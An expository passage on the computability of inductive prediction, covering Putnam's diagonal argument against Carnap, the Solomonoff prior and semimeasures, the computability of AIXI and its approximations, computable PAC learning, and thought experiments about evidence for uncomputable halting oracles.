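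An agent can't pick the total programs out of the full list either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice shows that no program can decide which programs have a given property that depends only on what they compute, unless all programs have it or none do. This rules out a general test for whether a program always returns proper probabilities.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

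From the 1940s on, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades trying to define a "degree of confirmation", a number that measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Universal Prediction*, by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2018), Carnap did not think a machine could invent scientific theories, but he believed a mechanical procedure could often calculate the degree of confirmation once someone supplied the evidence and the hypothesis.

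Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that this project could not succeed. The essay, reissued as *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), aims to show that no definition of degree of confirmation can be adequate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, puts Putnam's argument in terms of predictors for a stream of bits. Putnam wanted a predictor to meet two conditions:

- On every computable sequence, its probability for the bit that actually comes next approaches 1.
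- The predictor is itself computable.

No predictor meets both. Given any computable predictor p, we can write a program that prints a sequence on which p fails:

```
defeat:   start with an empty sequence
          repeat forever:
              compute the probability that p gives to a 1 coming next
              if it is more than one half, print 0
              otherwise, print 1
```

Take Laplace's rule of succession, a simple predictor from the eighteenth century. If k of the first t bits were ones, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(t + 2) that the next bit is a 1. We can measure its errors by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, added up over time. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two bits. The defeating sequence begins like this:

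| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The sequence alternates between 1 and 0, but Laplace's rule never captures this pattern because it uses the count of ones and not their order. After 100 symbols, its total loss is about 103 bits. A program that prints 1010… forever predicts every symbol with certainty and has zero loss.

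The same happens to every computable predictor p. The next symbol is always one to which p gave a probability of at most one half, so p loses at least one bit per symbol. Assigning probability one half to each outcome every time would have done no worse. Yet the defeat program, a fixed program with p written into it, gets every symbol right.

If p supplies its probabilities only as approximations, the program may never determine whether one of them is exactly one half or slightly more. It can instead approximate each probability to within a small margin that shrinks at every step. It may then print bits whose probability was slightly above one half, but if the margins are small enough, p still loses more than 99.9 bits in the first 100 symbols.

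We could improve the predictor by adding the defeating sequence to its hypotheses. But the improved predictor is also a program, so it has a defeating sequence of its own.

### How much the argument proves

Putnam and Carnap disagreed about which patterns a predictor has to recognise. Putnam's example was a row of objects in which the ones at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate theory of those methods had to allow for it. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider a law like this. Carnap wanted to allow only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of the items just before it.

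Carnap's reply also has some force against the diagonal proof. The sequence that defeats a good predictor may be very strange, since the obvious way to generate it is to run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. The proof shows that any computable predictor misses some computable pattern, but it doesn't show that a scientist would ever encounter such a pattern.

Putnam also thought scientists had a method that escaped his argument. They wait for people to propose hypotheses, and use the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually settle on it. But as Sterkenburg explains, drawing on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, this method depends on an outside supply of proposals, and no program can provide one that includes every computable hypothesis. An agent that weighs hypotheses by probability would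 do just as well with the same supply. Putnam's argument therefore applies to all computable methods of prediction, and gives no special reason to reject Carnap's.

If hypotheses can be any sentences of arithmetic, computable probabilities are even harder to get. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a framework from 1982 that gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. These probabilities are not even definable in arithmetic, because a formula that defined them would also define which sentences are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. The paper then proposes a weaker framework based on provability. It allows probabilities that are definable in arithmetic, but they are still not computable.

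### Mixtures and dominance

To see what an agent can do instead, we need to describe precisely how it combines its hypotheses. A measure μ assigns each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x. If the data are flips of a fair coin, for example, every three-bit string has probability 1/8.

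Given measures μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, with positive weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1, the agent's overall probability is the mixture

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

To predict the next bit, the agent divides ξ(x1) by ξ(x), which gives the probability of a 1 after x.

No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture is at least as large as each of its terms: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every string x. This property is called dominance. For example, if a program that prints one fixed sequence has a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture gives any initial part of that sequence, however long, a probability of at least 1/1,000.

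Dominance and Putnam's construction together imply that a computable mixture always leaves out the program that defeats it. The mixture gives the first ten symbols of the defeating sequence a probability of at most 1/1,024. If the mixture included the defeating program with a weight of 1/1,000, that probability would have to be at least 1/1,000, which is a contradiction. With a smaller weight, the contradiction comes later, such as after 20 symbols for a weight of one in a million.

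### A class that is safe but incomplete

An agent could consider only programs that are certain to keep giving answers. For example, it could use programs that repeat steps only in loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, and we can recognise them from their text, so a program can list them all. The functions they compute are called primitive recursive, and they include addition, multiplication and testing whether a number is prime.

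The Open Logic Project's *Non-Primitive Recursive Functions* applies the diagonal argument to this list. The resulting function is computable, because a program can find the xth function on the list, apply it to x and add 1. But it differs from every function on the list, so it is not primitive recursive.

An agent that mixed all the primitive recursive predictors would be computable, though extremely slow. However, there is a computable sequence that it would never learn and that no predictor in the class predicts perfectly. Carnap's laws that depend on a fixed number of preceding items form a much smaller class with the same kind of limitation. This limitation may be acceptable in a practical design, but it means the agent does not consider every computable hypothesis.

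### All computable measures

The mixture could instead include every computable measure. There are only as many computable measures as there are programs, so we can give each a positive weight without the total exceeding 1. Sterkenburg notes that, whichever computable measure generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

A mixture of all computable measures can't itself be computable. If it were, some program would defeat it, and the mixture would have to leave that program out, yet it includes everything computable. So no program can list the computable measures. If one could, we could give the measures on the list weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and compute the mixture to any accuracy by adding terms until the remaining weights were small enough. Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture over computable measures in his 1964 paper and noted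 that it is uncomputable.

We can also think of the measures as rival prediction methods, without assuming that any of them describes how the data arise. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, is not hampered by the computability restrictions that statisticians face. On this view, we limit the class to computable measures because people can only use computable methods, and the mixture is useful because it never does much worse than any method in the class. But the mixture is not computable, so by the same standard nobody could use it.

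### Letting in programs that get stuck

Solomonoff's 1964 paper also contained the idea of accepting every program as a hypothesis, including those that may stop producing output. Leonid Levin made this idea rigorous around 1970. The Solomonoff–Levin approach uses all programs because they can be listed, whereas the total programs alone can't be.

It uses machines that read a stream of coin tosses and print bits they cannot erase. Each machine gives a string x a probability ν(x), the chance that its output begins with x. For example, a machine that copies its input represents a fair coin, while one that ignores its input and prints 0101… represents certainty that the bits will be 0101…

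Consider a machine that gets stuck immediately if the first toss is a 0, and otherwise copies the remaining tosses. The empty string has probability 1, since every output begins with it. But "0" and "1" each have probability 1/4, which add up to only 1/2. The missing 1/2 is the probability that the machine never prints anything. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses these same probabilities as a simple example.

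A function like this is a semimeasure. The definition requires that the empty string has a value of at most 1, and that

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

for every string x. In a measure, the two sides are always equal. In a semimeasure, the difference between them is the probability that the output stops after x.

The Solomonoff prior M is the semimeasure of a universal machine, which can imitate every other machine of this kind. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as

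M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which x is complete, so that longer versions of the same program do not count again.

We can approach M(x) from below in the same way as Chaitin's Ω, by adding 2^−|p| each time we find another program p that prints x. If we have found only the programs 110, 0111 and 10010, our estimate is 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.22. Later discoveries can only raise this estimate. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it in this way. Sterkenburg points out that machines of this kind produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

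### A class that contains its own mixture

M dominates every semimeasure in this class. Suppose the description of some machine takes 20 bits. The coin tosses spell out that description with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, and the universal machine then behaves like the machine described. So M(x) is always at least about a millionth of the probability this machine gives to x.

For this reason, M can also be defined equivalently as a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. In a common version, a semimeasure whose shortest description has k bits gets weight 2^−k. There are many such priors because there are many universal machines, but as *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) notes, they all agree up to a constant factor. This factor can be very large, so two priors may still make quite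 different predictions from the same data.

Unlike the mixture of all computable measures, M belongs to the class it mixes. The universal machine is one of the machines that read coin tosses and print bits, so its semimeasure is on the list. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which is only that a computable mixture leaves out the program that defeats it. M is lower semicomputable, and the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a member that dominates all the rest.

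### Why the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable

M cannot also be computable. Leike and Hutter prove this with Putnam's construction. If a program could compute M, it could also compute the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and therefore the sequence that defeats M. A program of perhaps 1,000 bits would then generate this sequence. By the formula for M, that program alone would give every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2^−1,000. But the construction roughly halves the probability at each symbol, so after 1,010 symbols it is at most about 2^−1,010. These bounds contradict each other, so no program can compute M.

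If we try to carry out the construction, we can't complete the comparison with one half. We have only rising estimates of M(x1) and M(x), and their ratio can go up or down as the estimates improve, so we never know whether it has settled on one side of one half. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) credits Putnam with the underlying result that a prior of this kind can't be computable, though Putnam was arguing against Carnap.

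The mixture of all computable measures therefore fits Demski's remark in *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model* that most AI theories limited to computable models are themselves uncomputable. So does Solomonoff's theory, though its class of models is slightly larger. The word "most" is needed because a theory limited to primitive recursive predictors is computable.

Demski's point that such an AI could not understand its own design fits the mixture of computable measures better than Solomonoff's theory. This mixture is outside its own class, so an agent using it gives a prior of zero to the hypothesis that the data follow the mixture, whereas Solomonoff's mixture M gives itself a positive weight.

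### Is the enlarged class a natural one?

Sterkenburg doubts that lower semicomputable semimeasures are a natural description of the possible prediction methods. In his view, theorists introduced semimeasures mainly because they needed a class with a universal member. Some have interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the data end, perhaps because the agent dies or the universe stops. Sterkenburg objects that if we can encode any prediction problem as an endless stream of bits, we could encode such an ending in the stream too.

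Sterkenburg also has a more technical objection. An agent needs the probability of the next symbol, not of the whole sequence. M is lower semicomputable and so belongs to its own class, but the next-symbol probabilities derived from it are not lower semicomputable. He asks why, if we give up on computability altogether, we shouldn't use the mixture over all computable measures, which is simpler and loses no probability.

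Wyeth and Hutter defend the larger class as unavoidable. To approximate the mixture from below, a program must at least be able to list its members, and no algorithm can filter out the ones that lose probability. They also describe several ways to make sense of the loss. Take the machine that gets stuck half the time:

- If the loss means that the data end, there is a one-half chance that no symbol ever comes.
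- If the loss is a defect of the predictor, we can rescale its probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 0 and 1 an equal chance.
- If the loss represents complete ignorance, the probability of a 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that lost probability matches a real chance of death. They find that treating the lost probability as ignorance can make an agent's calculations somewhat easier to approximate.

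Other researchers have enlarged classes for the same reason. Sterkenburg cites Per Martin-Löf, whose 1966 definition of a random sequence uses all statistical tests of a comparable kind because that class contains a universal test. He also quotes Vovk and Watkins, who in 1998 called Levin's enlargement "a very natural solution" to a similar problem that lacks a best computable method. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) goes further and argues that Solomonoff's prior can deal with any inductive inference problem.

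The defenders have a good answer to the objection that semimeasures are strange hypotheses: M dominates every computable measure, so it learns every computable pattern whether or not the extra hypotheses make sense. Including them only leaves somewhat less weight for the others. Their answer to Sterkenburg's point about use is weaker, because anyone who wants a prediction from M has to stop improving the estimate at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which never learns some computable sequence.

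## How closely can a real program approximate the ideal predictor?

We can produce better and better estimates of the Solomonoff prior M by running programs in parallel. How useful the estimates are depends on what we know about their error, and we can know much less about the error for some uncomputable quantities than for others.

### Levels of uncomputability

A program can estimate a computable number such as π with a guaranteed error bound. For example, 3.14159 is within 0.00001 of the true value. For a lower semicomputable quantity such as M, each estimate is only a guaranteed minimum, and the true value could be much higher. For a limit computable quantity, the estimates still converge to the true value, but they may rise and fall on the way, so any given estimate may be too high or too low. Some quantities are not even limit computable, which means no single program produces estimates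 that converge to the right value in every case.

A halting oracle would make every limit-computable quantity computable. Suppose the current estimate is 0.40. We write a program that keeps improving the estimate and halts if it ever moves more than 0.01 away from 0.40, and we ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it does, we repeat the test with a later estimate. Once the answer is no, the true value is within 0.01 of our estimate. Quantities on higher levels of what logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy need a stronger oracle, one that decides halting for machines that themselves use a halting oracle, and so on.

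Leike and Hutter worked out where several versions of Solomonoff's prior belong in this hierarchy. Their *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) does the same for AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a similar prior to choose its actions.

| Quantity | Level |
|---|---|
| The Solomonoff prior M | Lower semicomputable |
| Next-symbol probabilities from M | Limit computable, but not lower semicomputable |
| M without the programs that print only finitely many symbols | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
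| AIXI's choices, as first defined for an endless future | Not limit computable on some universal machines |
| Choices within a fixed margin of the best, with a revised definition of value | Limit computable |

### Why the predictions are harder than the prior

If x is the data so far, the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose our estimates are 1/16 for M(x1) and 1/8 for M(x), which gives a prediction of 1/2. If we then find a three-bit program that prints x followed by a 0, the estimate of M(x) rises to 1/4 and the prediction falls to 1/4. If we find another three-bit program that prints x followed by a 1, the estimates become 3/16 and 3/8, and the prediction returns to 1/2. Both estimates approach their true values and M(x) is never zero, so the ratio converges.

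The predictions are therefore limit computable, but some cleverer method might still approach them from below. Leike and Hutter proved that none does, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose that a program could produce rising estimates of every prediction. Then we could use it to generate a sequence:

```
fool:   repeat forever:
            find a number t such that, after t more 1s,
                an estimate of the probability of another 1 goes above one half
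            print 1 t times, then print 0
```

The search always succeeds. If the sequence continued with 1s forever, it would be computable, so the Solomonoff predictor, which learns every computable sequence, would eventually give the next 1 a probability above one half. Because the estimates only rise, once an estimate exceeds one half, the true probability does too. So whenever the program prints a 0, the predictor has given that 0 a probability below one half. The predictor therefore never learns the sequence, which is a contradiction because the sequence is computable. The proof fails for estimates that can fall again, because the search might stop at an estimate that later drops below one half.

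### Discarding programs that get stuck

Some of the programs that contribute to M print a few symbols and then print nothing more. Removing them makes the prior harder to approximate, even though it seems like an improvement, because we would have to know which programs print forever.

To prove this, Leike and Hutter designed a universal machine with an extra series of programs. One of them prints 1110, then runs an endless series of searches, printing another 0 each time a search succeeds. If a search never ends, the output stops. The machine can also run every ordinary program in two ways, with its output unchanged or with every bit flipped, so the ordinary programs contribute equally to 1110 and 0001. The new prior of 1110 is exactly 1/16 higher than that of 0001 if that extra program prints forever, and equal to it otherwise.

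If a program's estimates converged to these priors, it would eventually settle on the right answer about whether each extra program prints forever. For some choices of searches, no program can do this.

Solomonoff himself corrected for the lost probability by rescaling the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The rescaled prior is no longer lower semicomputable, but it is limit computable, and so are its predictions.

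### An ideal agent

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of an agent that both predicts and acts. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It gives every lower semicomputable environment some prior weight, with more for those with shorter descriptions, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, usually giving less weight to distant rewards.

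AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If it were, a program could simulate it and give the agent no reward as long as it does what AIXI would do, but the maximum reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI would gradually learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour. But it gives this environment some positive weight, say one in a million, so it would always expect at least a millionth of the maximum reward from doing something else. Once it expected less than that from its usual behaviour, it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program simulates it correctly.

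The first of two obstacles to making AIXI limit computable is ties between actions. If two actions have the same value, the order of their estimated values may keep changing, and no program can recognise every tie. An agent that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best, such as 0.01, doesn't need to recognise ties.

The second is that Hutter's definition for an endless future counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then zero reward forever. An agent that knew this environment and followed the definition would choose the second action. Leike and Hutter count every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment later stops. With this change, for any fixed margin, some agent within that margin of optimal is limit computable, even with an endless future.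 The margin can shrink over time at any computable rate.

AIXI also explores too little to be sure of learning its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit computable agent that explores more, so its average performance approaches the best possible.

### When should the program stop?

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be at least limit computable, because otherwise it can't guide practice. A limit computable quantity has an anytime algorithm, which we can interrupt at any time to take its current answer. That answer is close to the true one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but we can't tell from the run whether it has. An estimate that has stayed at 0.50 for a million steps may drop to 0.25 because another short program has printed the data.

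Sterkenburg presents a dilemma about how to decide when to stop computing an estimate of M. If a program decides, for example by running all programs of up to t bits for 2^t steps once t symbols have arrived, the whole procedure is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could decide, no program can carry out the whole procedure, and having computable estimates of M doesn't provide a way to obtain its predictions.

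The first option may be good enough, depending on which sequences it misses. Generating the defeating sequence by simulating the predictor takes longer than making the predictions. With the stopping rule above, symbol t + 1 takes more than 2^t steps, so an environment that worked this way would have to slow down enormously or speed up its computation with each symbol.

### Approximations that never agree

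Solomonoff priors based on different universal machines can make very different predictions at first. Defenders reply that the differences fade because each prior dominates all the others, so their predictions converge with probability 1 on data from any computable source. They also answer the objection that the priors are uncomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders can't use both replies at once.

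An arbitrary choice of universal machine or stopping rule can make two computable approximations, P and Q, disagree forever. Q has a defeating sequence, on which it never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half. P can include this sequence among its hypotheses. If the sequence comes up, P becomes almost certain of each symbol while Q does not, and more data will never make their predictions converge. The predictions of the exact priors do converge, but nobody can compute them.

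Defenders could answer that an approximation is only a tool for reporting an agent's real prior, which is exact. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have an uncomputable prior.

### An ideal as a guide

Solomonoff's theory might still be useful as a standard. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Designers can limit the length and running time of programs, then raise those limits to get closer to the exact theory. Sterkenburg compares this to philosophers' ideals of rationality, which people can try to approach but could not meet with their limited minds.

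Sterkenburg is sceptical, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation if we choose the universal machine to suit it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out that a language model is a deterministic Turing machine even when its words seem random, because it uses a pseudo-random number generator. This means the model is computable, so it can't learn every computable sequence. But computability alone doesn't show that the model is close to Solomonoff's theory in any useful sense.

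The advice to approximate Solomonoff's prior also doesn't specify which universal machine a designer should use, or which of two rough approximations is better. Sterkenburg thinks designers would do better to ask what assumptions their method makes about the data, since every computable method makes some.

### Limiting time and using proofs

Some designs are not meant to learn every computable sequence. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps for each decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof, of limited length, that the program never overestimates this reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

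AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its length limit l and time limit t that has such a proof. But it ignores good programs that lack one, and each decision takes around t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, that is about 10^30 times the limit for a single program.

Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, let the time limit grow with the data and use proofs to set it. Their learner starts from a fixed set of axioms. After n bits of data, it does the following:

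- It derives the first n theorems and picks out those that prove that some function is total, meaning that a program for it halts on every input.
- It applies each of these functions to n, and takes the largest result as its time limit.
- It runs all programs of up to n bits within this limit. It permanently discards those that contradict the data, and suspends those that run out of time.
- It predicts the next bit from the remaining programs, with more weight for shorter ones. A suspended program can return when the limit has grown, but it loses half its weight each time.

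This learner is computable, and it learns any sequence that some program prints within a time limit given by a function that can be proved total from the axioms. The theorem covers only deterministic sequences, and Zimmermann and Cremers leave random ones to future work.

Which sequences a learner misses depends on its axioms. A weak system called RCA₀ proves only the primitive recursive functions total. A learner based on it misses sequences whose generation time grows as fast as the Ackermann function, a computable function that outgrows every primitive recursive one. A learner based on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can learn these sequences but misses some that take even longer to generate.

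If the environment spends at most some fixed number of steps on each bit, a limit of n² steps for the first n bits is eventually enough, and even the axiom system RCA₀ is strong enough. Zimmermann and Cremers consider a fixed limit per bit a natural assumption unless the environment is malicious, but they put no such limit on the learner. By the hundredth bit, the learner may have to consider every program of up to 100 bits, so no real machine could keep up.

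### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks are much faster but have weaker guarantees. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs with limited length and running time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) starts from this experiment. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its log loss on the next symbol. The mixture of all the programs, weighted by how often they occur in training, has the lowest possible average loss. A network that reached this loss would make the same predictions as the mixture, and could adapt to a new sequence without changing its parameters. Raising the limits on program length and running time brings the mixture closer to Solomonoff's.

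Later researchers changed how the programs generate data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) uses machines that run until they halt, whereas Solomonoff's machines print symbols as they go and may never halt. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) mentions a 2026 extension that also evolves the generator of the random programs.

Real networks don't reach the lowest possible loss, so Li and Teng asked how much a small gap matters. They measure a predictor's error by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones. Suppose a network's total log loss is on average 0.001 bits above the minimum. For an environment with a prior weight of one in a million, their upper bound on the total error is about 22 for the exact mixture but about 1,100 for the network.

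Large errors of this kind can occur. Suppose an environment prints one fixed sequence, and the mixture gives its opening bits a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that a predictor agrees with the mixture except that, after this opening, its next 1,000 predictions are all one half. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the loss, and under the mixture the opening occurs only one time in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. In this environment, however, the opening always occurs, so the predictor always makes these 1,000 predictions, and their total squared error is 500.

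The extra error, averaged over all environments by their prior weights, is only about as large as the gap in log loss. A network can therefore do very well overall and still fail badly on a rare kind of problem. Li and Teng show that the average error remains small if no environment is much more common in use than it was in training, which gives designers a reason to add synthetic data for important but rare tasks. For a fixed mixture, these results also provide a way to compare approximations, which Sterkenburg had found missing, though a better average score does not guarantee better predictions in every environment.

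### Learnable classes with no computable learner

Computability also matters in statistical learning theory, where a learner receives labelled examples instead of a stream of symbols. Suppose the examples are whole numbers labelled 0 or 1, and each hypothesis is a rule that labels every number. A class of rules is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some learner, given enough examples, will very probably return a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest in the class, whatever the source of the examples.

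By a classic theorem, a class of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of numbers that the rules can label in every possible way. It is two for rules that assign 1 to the numbers in one interval and 0 to all others. Such rules can label 3 and 8 in all four ways, but can't label 3 and 8 with 1 while labeling 5 with 0.

The theorem doesn't require the learner to be a program. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, added this requirement and found that a finite VC dimension is then no longer enough for learnability. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, describes one of their examples, a class with one rule for each program. Rule 5 labels 10 with a 1, labels 11 with a 1 only if program 5 halts on the input 5, and labels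 every other number 0. The other rules follow the same pattern, each with its own program and pair of numbers.

Each rule is computable, since it labels at most two numbers with a 1, and the class has a VC dimension of only one. But if every example is the number 10 labeled 1, the learner has to return rule 5. We could then apply that rule to 11 to find out whether program 5 halts on the input 5. A program that learned this class would therefore solve the halting problem.

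A learner that may return rules from outside the class can avoid this problem by considering all rules that label at most two numbers with a 1. Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked in *Open Problem* whether this freedom is always enough when a program can recognise the rules in the class. Sterkenburg proved that it is not by finding such a class that has a finite VC dimension but no computable learner, even among learners that may return rules from outside the class.

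More ordinary classes, such as the interval rules, do have computable learners. Sterkenburg also found an exact condition for a stronger kind of learnability, in which a program must also calculate how many examples are enough. If the learner has to return a rule from the class, the condition is that the VC dimension is finite and a program can always find a rule in the class with the fewest errors on the examples. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) reports that some classes can be learned by a program even though no program that learns them has a computable bound on the number of examples it needs.

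*Computable universal online learning* (2025) studies learners that receive examples one at a time. A learner that only has to succeed when some rule fits the data perfectly may run forever on any other data. A class that a program can learn in this sense may not be learnable by any program when no rule fits perfectly. The two kinds of learnability become equivalent again if a program can list the rules in the class.

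## Could evidence ever show that the world contains something uncomputable?

The output list and the Solomonoff prior are mathematical objects, but restricting an AI to computable hypotheses would matter more if the AI encountered something uncomputable in nature. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagined such a case in *is induction unformalizable?*, a mailing-list message.

### The sealed box

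In one thought experiment, aliens contact Earth and announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell halting oracles in sealed boxes that answer one question an hour and that buyers may not open. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids it. This AI uses a prior like Solomonoff's, which gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it announces that the sample must have answered every question correctly by chance.

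No number of further tests would help. Suppose the scientists ask 100 questions whose answers they already know. A box that guesses gets them all right with probability 2^−100, and an oracle with probability 1. If the box gets them all right, someone who started out thinking a guessing box a trillion times more likely than an oracle would now think an oracle about 10^18 times more likely than a guessing box. But the AI's probability for an oracle starts at zero and stays there, because updating only multiplies it.

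Dai concluded that Solomonoff's theory doesn't fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, because people would stop rejecting the oracle if they saw enough evidence for it.

But the AI's prior doesn't require it to conclude that the box succeeded by pure chance. The prior excludes only a box that is right about every program. It allows for a box containing a very fast computer or an enormous table of answers, and either explains the successes far better than guessing does. An AI that actually used Solomonoff's prior would soon expect the next answer to be right too, so it is less obvious that ruling out a box that is right about every program would harm its predictions.

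### A constant with a pattern

In a variant of the story without a seller, physicists find a theory that explains everything except the value of one number, such as the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. They work out many of its binary digits and notice that the nth digit is 1 exactly when the nth Turing machine halts on a blank tape. No program can compute such a number, so an AI limited to computable hypotheses gives the pattern a prior of zero. Most people would probably start to believe in the pattern after enough matches.

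The number of matches needed depends on the machines. If the list starts with the smallest machines, the first seven billion or so rule tables have four states or fewer, and every one of those machines that halts does so within 107 steps. The computable rule "the digit is 1 if the machine halts within 107 steps" therefore matches all of the first seven billion or so digits. With a limit of 47,176,870 steps, the proved maximum for five-state machines that halt, the rule matches more than 16 trillion digits.

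Physicists rarely measure a constant to more than about a dozen decimal digits, or about 40 bits. A match that long would be surprising and would need some explanation, but it would give no reason to prefer the uncomputable rule to the 107-step rule.

### Longer and longer time limits

Similarly, the sealed box could contain a computer that runs each program for K steps, then answers "halts" if the program has halted by then and "never halts" otherwise. This computer would be wrong only about programs that halt after more than K steps, so for any finite set of tests, some K is large enough for it to pass them all.

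Believers in the oracle can reply that the time limit K has to keep growing. Each time the box correctly identifies a slower program as one that halts, smaller limits are ruled out, while the oracle hypothesis stays equally simple. To be right about every program of up to n bits, K must be at least as large as the longest time any of them takes to halt. A program that prints a number that large has about n bits, so the prior weight of the time-limit hypothesis falls to about 2^−n. If someone gives the oracle a prior of 2^−300, correct answers about all programs of up to somewhat more than 300 bits would make an oracle more likely than any time limit.

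The reply is sound, but nobody could check that many answers. If we check them by running programs, K only has to exceed the number of steps we have run, and huge numbers such as 10^30 or 2^(2^2000) can be written in a few symbols. As we run more steps, the shortest description of a large enough K grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. If the box really were an oracle, anyone with a positive prior for the oracle would eventually prefer it to every time limit, but no program can calculate in advance how long that would take.

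We can sometimes prove that a program halts without running it. The six-state machine that mxdys found has been proved to halt, after far more than 2^(2^2000) steps. A box that only ran programs would answer that this machine never halts, so one hour with the sample would rule out every remotely practical time limit. But the aliens may have built in the same mathematical shortcuts that mxdys used.

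Hal Finney (2005) raised a broader version of this worry in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, a reply to Dai. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Finding a proof of a given length is an NP problem, since a program can check a proof quickly. Finney asked what would follow if every NP problem had a fast algorithm and the aliens had found one. Their box could then find any proof short enough for us to check, so it would pass every test whose answer we could confirm with such a proof, even though it was an ordinary computer.

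Any fixed testing procedure has this weakness. If the testers ask finitely many questions and judge the answers by a method that a program could follow, a computer with enough time could simulate the testers and find answers that satisfy them.

The two sides also measure simplicity differently. In English, "it halts" is shorter than "it halts within 10^30 steps". But if descriptions must be programs, the second rule has a short description and the first has none.

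### Which answers can we check?

The box gives two kinds of answer, and we can check them in different ways.

| The box's answer | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Running the program eventually confirms it | Only a proof that the program runs forever reveals the mistake |
| "Never halts" | Only a proof confirms it | Running the program eventually reveals the mistake |

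"Eventually" may mean longer than the universe will last. The easiest test uses machines that mathematicians have already classified, such as the 181,385,789 five-state machines that the bbchallenge collaboration settled. At one question an hour, asking about each machine would take about 20,700 years. A much faster method is to ask about a program that runs all of these machines in parallel and halts once, say, 90 million of them have halted. By halving the range of possible counts with each question, the scientists could find exactly how many machines halt in 28 questions, which would take a little over a day.

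Even a perfect score would prove little, because running all these machines for 47,176,870 steps each takes fewer than 10^16 steps in total, which a supercomputer could do within an hour.

The box would be more useful on questions nobody has settled, but we may be unable to check its answers to them. If its answer were that Antihydra halts, and this were true, we could in principle confirm it by running Antihydra. If its answer were that Antihydra never halts, we would need a proof to confirm it, and might never find one.

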